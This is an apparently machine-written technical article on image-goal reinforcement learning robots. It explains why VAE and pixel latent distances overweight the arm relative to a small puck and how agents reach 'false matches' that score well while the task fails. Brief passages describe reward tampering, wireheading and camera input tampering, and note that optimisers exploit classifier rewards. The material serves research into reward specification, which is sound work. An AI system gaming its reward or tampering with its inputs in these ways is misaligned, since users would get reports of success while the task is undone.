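# Image-goal agents that match the goal embedding but fail the task

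## How an agent learns to reach a goal given as a picture

An image-goal agent is a robot controller or simulated agent that receives its task as a picture. A user supplies a goal image showing how the scene should look at the end, and the agent acts until its own camera shows something close to it. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Others plan by searching a learned model's predictions for actions that lead to the pictured scene. Both approaches need a program to measure how close the current image is to the goal image, and that measurement replaces the user's own judgement of whether the task is done. The measurement can show a close match when the task is not done. Researchers have documented this problem in robot manipulation and have worked on fixes for several years.

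The standard example is a task in which a robot arm pushes a puck across a table. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene et al., 2020) simulates a puck 8 cm across and 2 cm high. A fixed camera is pointed at the table. The user places the puck at its target, takes a photograph, puts the puck back and gives the photograph to the agent. The agent can only slide the arm's hand in two dimensions, moving the puck by bumping into it, and it can only observe the puck through the camera. The photograph also shows the arm, wherever it happened to be when the picture was taken.

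### One policy for many goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Someone has to write a separate reward for each task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning instead makes the goal g an input to a single policy π(a | s, g), which chooses actions based on both the current state and the goal. The reward r(s, g) also depends on the goal.

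When the goal is given as a picture, the state is the current camera image and the goal is another image of the same kind. The goal could instead be a list of coordinates, one set per object. But Pong (2021), in the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse*, objects that such a list requires knowing in advance which objects will be on the table, usually needs extra sensors to track them, and can't include objects added later. A camera image avoids these problems.

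Many of these agents learn a Q-function, Q(s, a, g), which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in state s with goal g. Training takes a recorded step, from s by action a to the next state s′, and moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g),

the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Any policy can have produced the step, including a much worse one from earlier in training. And because the table responds to a push in the same way whatever the agent was aiming for, the programmer can take an old step, swap in a different goal, recompute the reward and train on it again. A push that sent the puck to the left while the goal lay to the right is a poor step for that goal and a useful one for some other. This trick, relabelling, multiplies the data that a slow physical robot can supply.

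Training works only if a program can compute the reward r(s, g) from two images, the current one and the goal. The simplest reward is 1 when the images are identical and 0 otherwise, but Pong points out that with continuous goals and some randomness in the world this is almost always 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Another option is to subtract one image from the other, pixel by pixel, but a change in lighting can then hide how close the agent is to its goal. The blogger declanoller, in *the rig family gcrl*, gives the example of a robot already standing in the living room shown in its goal image. If the lights dim, the pixel distance becomes large, although the robot is still at its goal. Pixel distance also works poorly for small objects. On a plain table seen from above, an 8 cm puck produces about the same pixel error 10 cm from its target as it does 40 cm away, because the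 puck and target outlines don't overlap in either case. The agent therefore gets no extra reward for pushing the puck closer until the outlines begin to overlap.

### The encoder and its loss

The usual remedy is to compare compressed descriptions of the images. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a short vector, its embedding or latent. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learns such an encoder without labels by pairing it with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the image from the vector. For each image s the encoder outputs a small Gaussian cloud, q(z | s), with a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and the decoder has to work from a point z drawn out of that cloud. Training maximises

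E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand term is large when the decoder rebuilds the original pixels well. The KL term measures how far the cloud departs from a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard Gaussian centred on the origin, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalised. This penalty pulls the clouds, which the encoder could otherwise place anywhere in the vector space, close enough to overlap. As a result, neighbouring points tend to decode to similar scenes, and a random draw from the prior tends to decode to a plausible one.

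After training, most systems keep only the mean of the cloud as the embedding, e(s), and reward the agent with the negative latent distance:

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖.

The reward is 0 when the embeddings coincide and falls as they move apart. The VAE's loss has no term for pucks, tasks or time. As declanoller notes, the VAE has no information about the order in which the camera took its images, so two successive frames are close together only because they look alike. The reward therefore rests on the assumption that scenes with similar pixels are also close in the sense the user cares about, which gives a large arm more weight than a small puck.

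Later systems replaced the VAE with other encoders but kept the formula. Many planners that search over a world model, a learned model that predicts future embeddings from actions, still score each predicted outcome by its latent distance to the goal. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) and *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) examine how well that distance can guide a planner.

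### Reinforcement learning with imagined goals

Nair, Pong and colleagues at Berkeley combined these pieces in an algorithm called RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), which they presented in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018).

1. **Collect images.** A simple exploration policy, such as random movement, drives the arm while the camera records. The simulated pushing tasks used 10,000 images; a task in which the arm only had to reach a position used 100.
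2. **Train the VAE.** The program fits the encoder and decoder to these images, with β = 5 (values between about 1 and 10 worked). The real embeddings never match the standard Gaussian exactly, so the program then fits a new Gaussian to them and uses that as the prior. The vectors can be very short: the version of RIG that *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020) rebuilt as a baseline has eight numbers per image.
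3. **Imagine a goal.** At the start of each practice episode the program draws a random vector z_g from the fitted Gaussian. This is the goal. Nobody has to arrange a scene or take a photograph.
4. **Act.** The policy receives the embedding of the current image together with z_g and outputs a movement of the hand, to which the program adds some noise for exploration. Every step goes into a store of past experience, the replay buffer.
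5. **Relabel and train.** The program draws old steps from the buffer and gives them new goals. Half of the goals are fresh draws from the Gaussian; the other half are embeddings of images that really did occur later in the same episode, a strategy from an earlier method, hindsight experience replay (HER). It recomputes the reward as −‖z′ − z_g‖, where z′ is the embedding of the next image, and updates the Q-function and the policy with a standard algorithm, TD3. At intervals it also trains the VAE further on images from the current policy, which by now may be reaching scenes that the first batch of images did not contain.
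6. **Take the user's goal.** At test time the user supplies a goal image g, the encoder computes z_g = e(g), and the policy acts on that vector exactly as it did on the imagined ones.

RIG learned to reach with a physical arm from about 10,000 samples, or an hour of robot time, and to push a puck from about 25,000. In simulation it performed nearly as well as an oracle, a comparison agent that used true positions for both its observations and its rewards. It beat the oracle when there were two pucks on the table. Nair and colleagues suspect that the oracle's reward, the distance between true positions, has local minima where an agent can get stuck, so a reward computed from the true state may not be a good one to learn from.

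RIG's training never uses the position of the puck. This was appealing because it let the robot learn from a camera alone. It also means that errors in how the encoder measures distance carry over to the policy, and nothing in training corrects them.

### How latent distance compared with pixel distance

Nair and colleagues argued against pixel distance because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images. They also had a more theoretical reason for using a VAE. If the latent distance weights each coordinate by the encoder's precision, the inverse of its variance (the Mahalanobis distance), then reducing the distance amounts to making the goal's vector more probable under the distribution the encoder outputs for the current image. An ordinary autoencoder outputs no such distribution, so its distances can't be interpreted this way, and in their experiments those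 distances often failed to produce meaningful behaviour.

Nair and colleagues then tested the choice of reward on the simulated pushing task, keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. They compared plain latent distance, a precision-weighted distance they call log probability, and the mean squared pixel error between the current image and the goal. Plain latent distance clearly outperformed log probability, which has the stronger theoretical justification, and learned faster than pixel error. They suggest that log probability did poorly because the weighted reward becomes enormous where the encoder's variance is very small, which makes learning harder. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, is weighted a hundredfold. Across three simulated tasks, plain latent distance matched or beat both alternatives.

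The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to pixel distance. Imagined goals exist only as vectors, so the program had to decode each one into an image before computing a pixel error, and the reconstruction may lose detail. A separate baseline, HER, used real goal images and a pixel reward and also struggled, but it differed from RIG in other ways, since its policy worked directly on raw pixels.

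The experiment showed that a policy trains better on latent distance than on pixel error in these tasks, but it didn't show that latent distance follows the puck. In the published NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviews of *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), one reviewer asked for a figure showing how the learned reward correlates with the oracle's hand-written one. In *ROLL* (2020), Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues plotted the latent distance of a whole-image VAE against the true distance of the object. They found that it tracked the true distance much less closely than the latent distance from an encoder that was given only the object.

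### Two scores, and the false match

Every episode of an image-goal agent therefore has two scores. Training improves the agent's own score, which is the latent distance between the final image and the goal image. The ground-truth metric comes from the real or simulated state, such as the distance in centimetres between the puck and its target, read from the simulator or measured with a ruler. RIG's simulated results use true positions, but they include the arm's position as well as the puck's.

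A false match is an episode that ends with the embedding close to the goal embedding while the ground-truth criterion is not met. To make this exact, fix a latent threshold ε and a true threshold δ. With s_T the final image and d the true distance of the puck from its target, the episode is a false match when

‖e(s_T) − e(g)‖ ≤ ε and d > δ.

In the pushing scene, the true threshold δ might be 4 cm, half the width of the puck. The arm moves to its exact position in the photograph and stops. The embeddings nearly match, but the puck is still 20 cm from its target. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in a successor of RIG. The user can choose δ directly because it has a natural unit. The latent threshold ε has none, because the scale of an embedding depends on how the encoder was trained, so a value of ε is meaningful only for one particular encoder.

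The two thresholds sort episodes into four kinds:

| | Puck within δ of its target | Puck farther than δ |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedding within ε of the goal** | Success on both scores | False match |
| **Embedding farther than ε** | Task done, low score (for example, the arm stands elsewhere) | Ordinary failure |

An unskilled agent falls in the bottom right of the table. Early in training, the arm wanders, the puck doesn't move anywhere useful, and the latent distance stays large. More practice can help such an agent because its reward can still rise substantially. In a false match, the reward is already near its maximum, and further training mostly reinforces the same behavior. The two cases are harder to separate than the table suggests. An agent that positions the arm correctly and then stops may end with a latent distance just above or just below ε, depending on how much the puck contributes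 to the embedding. If moving the puck would have raised the reward noticeably, the agent is at a local optimum and better exploration might help. If the reward would barely have changed, the distance measure itself needs to be fixed.

A false match also differs from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls rewriting the reward's source code wireheading, and adds feedback tampering, which means influencing the people who train a learned reward. On the pushing table, wireheading would mean altering the program that computes the latent distance, and input tampering would mean knocking the camera round until it faced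 a print of the goal photograph. In a typical false match, the camera records the table accurately and the program computes the reward as specified, so securing the camera and the code would not prevent the false match.

In one of the pushing tasks that Wang and colleagues built, the arm largely covers the puck from the camera's point of view. If the goal image happens to show the arm over the target, an agent could match it by putting the arm there, with the puck out of sight or missing. The definition above counts this as a false match, since the embedding is close to the goal's but the puck is in the wrong place. An auditor could fairly call it input tampering as well, if the agent had learned to use the arm to block the camera's view.

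## Specifying the goal: what a picture asks for beyond what the user wants

A goal image given to an agent such as RIG shows everything in front of the camera. In a puck-pushing task, the user cares about the puck's position, but the image also shows the arm's pose, the arm's shadow and anything else on the table. Nothing in the image marks the puck as the part that matters, and a distance computed over the whole image counts a mismatch in any of these.

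Roboticists call a goal given as a picture over-specified. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with a spoken instruction to lay the table, which leaves open how far the fork should be from the plate. A photograph fixes that distance, along with many other details nobody asked for. This extra detail could cause a problem in one task from *VIMA* (2022), which gives robots instructions that mix text and pictures. The agent must arrange certain objects as in a pictured scene, but unrelated objects sometimes occupy their places, and the agent has to move them away first. The picture shows only the target objects, so an agent judged on the whole image could never match it while the unrelated ones stayed in view. The task's success check avoids this by counting only the target objects.

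A picture can also leave out something the user does want. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes testing robots on putting objects into a given state, points out that a picture doesn't show where objects outside the frame should be, and that a photograph is a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another. A series of pictures from well-chosen camera positions would remove some of this ambiguity.

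### An arm that has to leave its pictured pose

Suppose the user parks the arm at the edge of the table before taking the photograph, and the episode also starts with the arm parked there. Put everything on one line, with the hand at 0 cm, the puck at 30 cm and the target at 50 cm, and ignore the width of the hand and puck. The hand moves 5 cm per time step. Suppose the distance to the goal picture adds the two position errors and, because the arm is larger, counts each centimetre of arm error three times:

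D = 3 · |hand − 0| + |puck − 50|

The factor of three is an assumption for this example. To do the task, the arm has to leave the pose that already matches the picture, push the puck and come back.

| Moment | Steps taken | Hand (cm) | Puck (cm) | D | Puck error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Hand reaches the puck | 6 | 30 | 30 | 110 | 20 |
| Puck reaches the target | 10 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 0 |
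| Hand back in its pictured pose | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

D is highest when the puck arrives, which is when the user would call the task done. If the reward is −D at every step, the round trip earns −1,650 in total, while an arm that never moves earns −20 per step. Without discounting, staying still earns more in any episode of up to 82 steps. With a discount factor of 0.98, it earns more even if the episode never ends, with a total of −1,000 against about −1,395. With a discount factor of 0.99, pushing the puck earns more in an endless episode. In the cases where staying still earns more, an agent that maximised this reward perfectly would leave the puck alone, so better exploration would not help.

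Weighting the arm and puck equally reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since staying still then earns more reward in episodes of up to 32 steps. If D counts only the puck, pushing is no worse than waiting at any step. The reward discourages the push because the goal includes the arm's pose, and the weighting affects only how strongly.

A planner that scores only the last predicted frame can do better, because it ignores the frames in between. It still has to predict at least 14 steps ahead for even a single 5 cm push, followed by a return, to score better than doing nothing.

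If the goal photograph shows the hand beside the puck at its target, the hand doesn't have to move back after pushing the puck. But this makes a false match more likely, because the agent can move the hand straight to its pictured position without pushing the puck.

### Taking the picture without the arm, or with the arm in a neutral pose

The easiest remedy is to move the arm out of the frame before taking the picture, which needs a few seconds of the user's time. But the camera will still show the arm while the robot works, so its images can fully match the goal picture only if the arm leaves the frame again. If the robot can move its arm out of the frame, it earns reward for doing so. An encoder trained almost entirely on images containing the arm may also give an unreliable embedding to a picture without it.

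A neutral pose avoids the encoder problem if the arm returns to that pose before the program compares the images. A builder could script the arm to retreat to the same parking position at the end of each episode, before the program computes the reward. The arm then looks the same in both pictures and contributes almost nothing to the difference. But the agent receives one score per episode instead of one per step, which slows learning, and a clumsy retreat can knock the puck off its target.

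RT-Sketch, which uses line drawings as goals, comes closest to testing a goal without the robot's arm in it. Sundaresan and colleagues hand-drew sketches over 500 final frames from robot demonstrations, including the table edges, drawers and relevant objects but not the arm. They trained a network on these and a larger set of contour drawings to turn photographs into sketches. They used this network to add a sketched goal to each of about 80,000 demonstrations, then trained the policy to imitate the demonstrations. They report that the policy works with drawings that omit the arm, even though the arm would probably have been visible in the final scene.

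They compared it with a policy of the same architecture that received photographs. The photograph policy often kept grasping and re-placing objects, trying to match the picture exactly, and sometimes undid its own progress or knocked things off the table. When the task was to move one object near another, this repeated handling occurred in 33% of trials with photographs and 6% with sketches. With five to nine extra objects on the counter, the rates were 67% and 13%, and the average error in the final object position was 7.95 pixels with photographs and 4.78 with sketches.

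This is only indirect evidence for leaving out the arm. A sketch drops the arm, textures and irrelevant objects together, so the experiment can't show which omission helped. The policies also imitate demonstrations and never compute a distance to the goal, so the result is more about pictures as instructions than as rewards. A weakness of sketches is that someone has to decide which outlines matter. When the task was to stand a can upright, both policies tended to move its centre close to the goal position but leave it on its side.

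### Marking pixels and where they should go

Instead of trimming the picture, the user can point at what matters. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, had found that with a pixel-by-pixel cost the arm and shadows outweigh small objects, and they let the user click on a point on the object and on the place where it should go. They call the clicked points designated pixels. The robot has a video-prediction model, trained on its own random interactions with objects, that predicts how the camera image will change if it carries out a given series of actions. The model works by shifting pixels from earlier frames, so it can also predict where the clicked point will move, as a probability distribution over image positions. The planner searches for actions that minimise

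c = Σ over t of E[‖d_t − d_g‖],

where d_t is the point's predicted position t steps ahead and d_g its destination. The arm's pose does not appear in this cost. In the worked example, the planner would be using the last column of the table. The user can also protect an object by clicking the same point on it as both start and destination, which tells the planner to keep it where it is.

The robot executes the first action of its plan, looks again and replans, so it needs to know where the marked point is now. This is the extra perception that the method requires. Ebert and colleagues compared three ways of getting it on pushing tasks, counting a trial as a success if the object ended within 15 pixels of its goal, about 7.5 cm:

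| How the robot keeps track of the point | Object starts 15 cm away (15 tasks) | Object starts 30 cm away (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| The video model's own predictions | 83% | 20% |
| A standard tracker from the OpenCV library | 83% | 45% |
| A learned registration network | 83% | 66% |

The registration network aligns the current image with the first image and, if the user supplies one, with a goal image. Ebert and colleagues report that adding a goal image makes the positioning more precise, because alignment with it gets easier as the object nears its destination. The goal image causes fewer problems here than in RIG, because the program uses the alignment only around the marked points. But the user also has to arrange a scene, photograph it and mark the point in the photograph.

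Tracking can fail without any sign in the cost. The program gives an alignment more weight when the colours at the matched points agree, and Ebert and colleagues warn that with several objects of the same colour the network may identify the wrong one. The planner could then push the wrong puck, or none, while its cost fell. The target also has to stay visible throughout, which rules out tasks such as putting something in a box and closing it. One camera fixes a position only in two dimensions, so a task such as lifting an object to a certain height needs a second camera and marks in both views. A single marked point also doesn't determine an object's orientation.

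### Inferring the goal from several pictures of success

Some goals can be met in many positions. If the user wants the fork to the right of the plate, the pair can be anywhere on the table. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes such a goal with five pictures of success, from which a classifier learns to estimate the probability that a new image also shows success. That probability is the reward, but values below a threshold count as zero to limit the damage from uncertain guesses.

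Five pictures are far too few to train an image classifier from nothing, so Xie and colleagues prepare it on other tasks first. For each known task, the program starts from a shared set of weights θ and takes a gradient step on a few success images:

θ′ = θ − α ∇ Σ L(1, f(o; θ)),

where f(o; θ) is the classifier's output for image o, L is its classification error and α the step size. It then tests the adapted weights θ′ on other successes and failures from the same task, and changes θ so that the step works better. The preparation images show the arm in random poses, in successes and failures alike. The arm's pose therefore doesn't help to predict the label, and the classifier can learn to ignore it.

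The user supplies only five pictures, but someone must first collect training data for the classifier. For arranging pairs of real objects, that data covered 122 tasks with roughly 25 successes and 45 failures each, 5,490 different images in all. The classifier then did substantially better than pixel distance or an autoencoder's latent distance on 20 tasks with objects that were not in the training data. Its most common failures came from unfamiliar objects elsewhere in the scene.

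Xie and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated rope of pearls that a gripper had to bend into a given shape, regardless of the rope's colour or place on the table. To score an attempt, they aligned the rope's centre of mass with that of the goal rope and averaged the distance between corresponding pearls. They used 30 test shapes with five pictures each. For the pixel and autoencoder distances, they took the distance to the nearest of the five pictures.

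| Source of the reward | Median distance to the goal shape (middle half of tasks) |
|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 (0.34–0.70) |
| Autoencoder latent distance | 0.59 (0.50–0.69) |
| Classifier from five successes | 0.27 (0.18–0.34) |
| Oracle using the true pearl positions | 0.16 (0.13–0.23) |

The classifier's error was half that of either distance. Pixel distance did slightly better than the autoencoder, but Xie and colleagues don't expect its rope result to carry over to real scenes. The simulated images were clean, with a fixed background, and pixel distance had done badly on their real images with new objects.

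In most of the rope tasks where the classifier led to a poor result, the learning algorithm had raised the classifier's score by finding rope shapes that the classifier wrongly accepted. This is a false match like those that occur with latent distances, except that the score is a classifier's probability, and it gets more likely as the optimiser searches harder. It can also affect later tasks in a sequence, because Xie and colleagues use the classifier to determine when the first arrangement is finished and the second may begin. One remedy they suggest for future work is retraining the classifier on the shapes it wrongly accepted.

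### Marking the target with a mask

A mask is a black-and-white image in which the pixels belonging to the chosen object are switched on. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks*, add one to the robot's camera image at every time step. The policy never receives a goal photograph, so there is no pictured pose to match. In their expanded version of the work, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the mask also supplies a reward when the camera rides on the robot, because the object fills more of the image as the robot approaches. If R′ is the fraction of pixels that are switched on, the reward is

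R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1.

An object that fills 1% of the image earns 0.05 and one that fills 10% earns 0.46.

With perfect masks from the simulator, two kinds of robot arm came within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials, both for objects seen in training and for new ones. Agents given the target's true 3D position did so in about 98.9%. In a harder task, grasping an object and lifting it 30 cm, nine of eleven training runs with mask goals and mask rewards succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with two of eleven with 3D positions and a distance reward. The mask reward in this task counted the mask only when it lay between the gripper's fingers, so the arm learned to line up its grasp.

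On a physical robot, an object detector has to supply the masks, so the method depends on the detector's accuracy. A Franka arm trained from scratch in the real world learned to reach its targets within 60,000 steps when a detector called Detic drew the masks, but failed with another detector, Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO often marked things that weren't the target, and Shahriar and colleagues report that the agent tried to collect reward from these false masks. The same team had more success using Grounding DINO to run a simulation-trained policy on a different arm, which came within 15 cm of familiar objects in 96% of 25 trials. That policy had already finished training, so it could not learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

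A mask of this kind identifies the object to go to but not where that object should end up, so on the pushing table it would guide the hand to the puck but not the push that follows. The size reward doesn't suit that table either, because a puck looks much the same size to a fixed overhead camera wherever it lies. Shahriar and colleagues state that this reward assumes a camera on the robot. Researchers with fixed cameras have also used masks to specify the destination. In *ROLL*, for example, Wang and colleagues compute the reward from the segmented object.

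### When the whole picture is the goal

Sometimes the arm's pose is what the user wants. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes a simulated arm at a table with three cubes and two boxes, and 24 goals, each given as an image. Six of the goals are arm postures, and an attempt at one succeeds if the arm's joints end close to the pictured configuration. The others are reaching a cube (two goals), pushing one (eight), and picking one up and placing it (eight).

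An image distance dominated by the arm helps with posture goals. Removing the arm from the picture or training the encoder to ignore it would erase the instruction. A posture picture can still over-specify the goal because it also shows the cubes, and an agent that matched the whole image would have to return them to their pictured positions too.

All 24 goals are small colour images, and an image of a posture may look much like an image of the arm beside a cube it has just pushed. The experimenters can tell them apart because they sorted the goals into groups and gave each group its own success test. A user who supplies only the image does not tell the agent which kind of goal it shows. The agent has to get that information another way, through a clicked point, a set of examples, a mask or a written instruction. An auditor also needs it to decide whether the ground-truth metric should measure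 the arm's joints or the object.

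## Why pixel and VAE distances favour the robot arm over a small object

The example of the parked arm assumed that each centimetre of arm error counts three times as much as a centimetre of puck error. The real weighting depends on how the program compares the images. With raw pixels, it depends on how much of the picture the arm and the puck each fill. A VAE changes the weighting, sometimes giving the puck more weight and sometimes leaving it out of the embedding. Even with equal weights, the agent has a reason to reduce the arm error first, because its motors move the arm directly and the puck moves only when something touches it.

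### Pixel error grows with area

In a hypothetical 84 by 84 pixel image, the arm covers 900 pixels, the puck covers 25, and both differ from a plain table by one unit of brightness. If the puck is in the wrong place and doesn't overlap its position in the goal image, 25 pixels show table where the goal shows puck, and another 25 show puck where the goal shows table. Each mismatched pixel adds 1² to the squared error, so the misplaced puck adds 50. An arm misplaced in the same way adds 2 × 900 = 1,800, which is 36 times as much.

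That ratio equals the ratio of the two areas, so changing the resolution doesn't help. At 48 by 48 pixels, the size Wang and colleagues used, the puck would cover about 8 pixels and the arm about 294.

A small arm misplacement can also add more error than a large puck misplacement. If the arm is a 30-by-30 square and sits one pixel too far to the left, it exposes a strip of 30 pixels on one side and covers a strip of 30 on the other, which adds 60 to the error. A misplaced puck adds at most 50. An image with the arm in place and the puck at the far end of the table therefore has a lower error than one with the puck on target and the arm one pixel off. Giving the puck six times the arm's contrast would offset its smaller size, since the error grows with the square of the contrast, but few scenes allow that.

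Some rewards use the distance itself instead of its square, as RIG does with embeddings. The puck then hardly affects the reward until the arm is in place. When both are misplaced, the pixel distance is √1,850 ≈ 43.0, and correcting only the puck reduces it to √1,800 ≈ 42.4, a drop of 0.6. If the arm is already in place, the same correction reduces the distance by 7.1.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured the same imbalance in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*. They placed the arm and the object independently in nine object tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner they tested penalised moving only the hand by 5 cm between 2.6 and 14 times as heavily as leaving only the object off target by the task's success threshold. The bias persisted with raw pixels and with several large pretrained encoders, including DINOv2,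 CLIP and V-JEPA 2.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, measured how much each image region contributed to the distance from the goal image. They tried 300 action sequences from each of 360 states in simulated manipulation tasks and compared the resulting images with the goal using DINOv3, another pretrained encoder. Robot regions accounted for 33.09% of the distance and the object for 2.80%. The object accounted for 0.31% of the variation in score between action sequences, so it mattered even less for choosing between them.

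The remaining 64.12% came from the background, which would contribute nothing in the pixel example if it stayed the same. Some of that share may still be due to the arm, because one of the two images shows background where the arm has moved away, and because encoders of this type compute each patch's features partly from the rest of the image.

### What a VAE keeps, shrinks and drops

The ratio of 36 doesn't carry over to a VAE's embedding. A simplified VAE with a linear encoder and decoder shows what happens to it. The training images vary along a set of directions, each a fixed pattern of pixels that brighten or darken together, and λ is the variance of the images along one direction. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) proves that the best linear VAE encodes the directions with the largest λ, the principal components of the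 data.

Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, solved the case with a general β, the weight on the KL penalty. Let σ² be the decoder noise, the variance that the decoder allows around each pixel it predicts. With a standard Gaussian prior, the VAE keeps a direction only if

λ > βσ²,

and the latent mean, which serves as the embedding, then has variance

1 − βσ²/λ

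along that direction.

The threshold comes from comparing the VAE's loss with and without encoding the direction. If the VAE ignores the direction, the decoder can't reproduce that variation, and the loss is (β/2)·u, where u = λ/(βσ²). If it encodes the direction optimally, the remaining reconstruction error and the KL penalty add up to (β/2)·(1 + ln u). The two losses are equal at u = 1, and encoding gives the lower loss for any larger u.

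Here are some illustrative values with βσ² = 1. The last two columns give the average squared distance between two randomly chosen images along the direction.

| Variance λ | Variance of the latent mean | Squared distance in pixels | Squared distance in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 0.9997 | 7,200 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 200 | 1.98 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0 (dropped) | 1.6 | 0 |

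Suppose the arm varies along a direction with λ = 3,600 and a fairly large object along one with λ = 100. Their pixel distances differ by a factor of 36, but their latent distances differ by only about 1%, because the VAE rescales every direction well above the threshold to a variance of about 1. This may partly explain why latent distance did better than pixel distance in the experiments by Nair and colleagues.

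Suppose the arm has λ = 100 and a small puck has λ = 1.25. The arm-to-puck ratio is 80 in pixel space and about 5 in latent space, so the VAE reduces the arm's advantage, but the arm still dominates. If the puck's λ is 0.8, the puck is missing from the embedding, and no reward computed from that embedding can depend on it, however the program weights the coordinates.

The puck's λ depends on the sizes of both the puck and the table. If the puck is equally likely to be in any of N non-overlapping places, the variance λ is 25/N along each of N − 1 directions. Twenty places give λ = 1.25, and 31 places give about 0.8. The 900-pixel arm has room for only about six separate places, which gives λ = 150. Giving the puck a larger area to move in can therefore lower its λ below the threshold without changing its appearance.

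The length of the embedding also limits what a VAE can keep. When there are fewer coordinates than directions, the linear model keeps the directions with the largest λ. Wang and colleagues used whole-scene VAEs with four or six coordinates for pushing tasks. A linear VAE with six would use five for the arm's directions, leaving one for the 19 directions along which the puck varies.

The linear model also suggests why the precision-weighted distance did worse than the plain one in RIG's tests. The encoder's variance along a kept direction is βσ²/λ, so dividing by it multiplies the arm's squared distance by 100 and the puck's by only 1.25. This raises the ratio of the arm's squared distance to the puck's from about 5 to about 400, which is higher than with raw pixels. Nair and colleagues blamed the worse results on very large rewards, which in the linear model arise along directions with large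 λ, such as the arm's.

### How far deep VAEs follow the linear result

Nobody has a formula this simple for the deep networks that image-goal agents use. Lucas and colleagues tested how well the linear analysis carries over by training VAEs with 200 latent coordinates on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They counted a coordinate as collapsed if the encoder's output stayed almost identical to the prior for at least 99% of the images, so it carried almost no information. With σ² fixed at 10, 90% of the coordinates collapsed, compared with 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. More of the embedding collapsed at higher decoder noise, as the linear model predicts.

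The match was looser elsewhere. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, collapse fell from 81% to 3% as σ² went from 10 to 1, then rose to 33% at 0.1 before falling to zero. When the MNIST networks learned σ², they ended with values between 1.18 and 1.32 regardless of the starting value, but the share of coordinates that collapsed ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the start. Lucas and colleagues attribute such differences to local optima, which the linear VAE doesn't have when it learns σ².

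Local optima could matter for a small object near the threshold. With β = 1 and λ = 1.25, encoding the direction lowers the linear VAE's loss by only 0.013, compared with about 47 for λ = 100. A deep network could easily finish training without achieving such a small improvement.

Wang and Ziyin ran similar checks with two-layer nonlinear networks. On synthetic data, their formula correctly predicted the β at which the whole embedding collapsed. On MNIST, the predicted thresholds matched the results qualitatively, and the generated digits became blurrier and less varied as β rose. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) disputes their claim that learning the encoder's variance plays no part in collapse. The dispute doesn't change the threshold used here, because that threshold assumes a learned variance. With a learned variance, the directions the encoder leaves out collapse in both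 analyses.

None of these experiments used images of an arm and an object. A deep encoder also has an advantage in that setting, since it can record the puck's position as two coordinates instead of using one for each direction. By a rough calculation with σ² = 1, knowing which of 20 places holds the puck reduces the decoder's squared error by 25 × 19/20 ≈ 23.8, half of which (11.9) counts towards the training objective. Identifying one place out of 20 adds at least ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to the KL term, which is multiplied by β. Encoding the puck therefore improves the objective until β reaches about 4, whereas the linear VAE drops the puck at 1.25. For the arm and its six places, the same calculation gives a limit of about 200. Between 4 and 200, the best deep VAE would record the arm and leave out the puck.

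Published values of β are hard to place on this scale. Wang and colleagues trained their VAEs with σ² = 1 and β = 20 or 30, which falls inside that range if the program sums the squared error over all pixels. If it averages over pixels, the same β penalises the embedding far more heavily. Nair and colleagues used β = 5 with a decoder that treats each pixel as a probability, so there is no σ² to put into the formula. Contrast and object size also vary between set-ups. The calculation shows that a VAE can lose a small object while reconstructing most of the image well, but a builder has to check whether a particular encoder has done so.

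It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from pretrained encoders losing the object and how much from the rest of the image outweighing it. Sakib and colleagues report that a linear readout of the same frozen features locates the object cleanly, although the distance over those features favours the arm. Liu and Ding trained readouts on DINOv3 features and got a correlation of 0.94 with the true hand-to-object distance in reaching tasks, but only 0.01 with the object's distance to its goal in placing tasks. The two teams used different scenes and readouts, so both results may be right. Changing the weighting could be enough if the features contain the object's position, but otherwise the agent needs a different encoder.

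### The arm moves directly and the object only through contact

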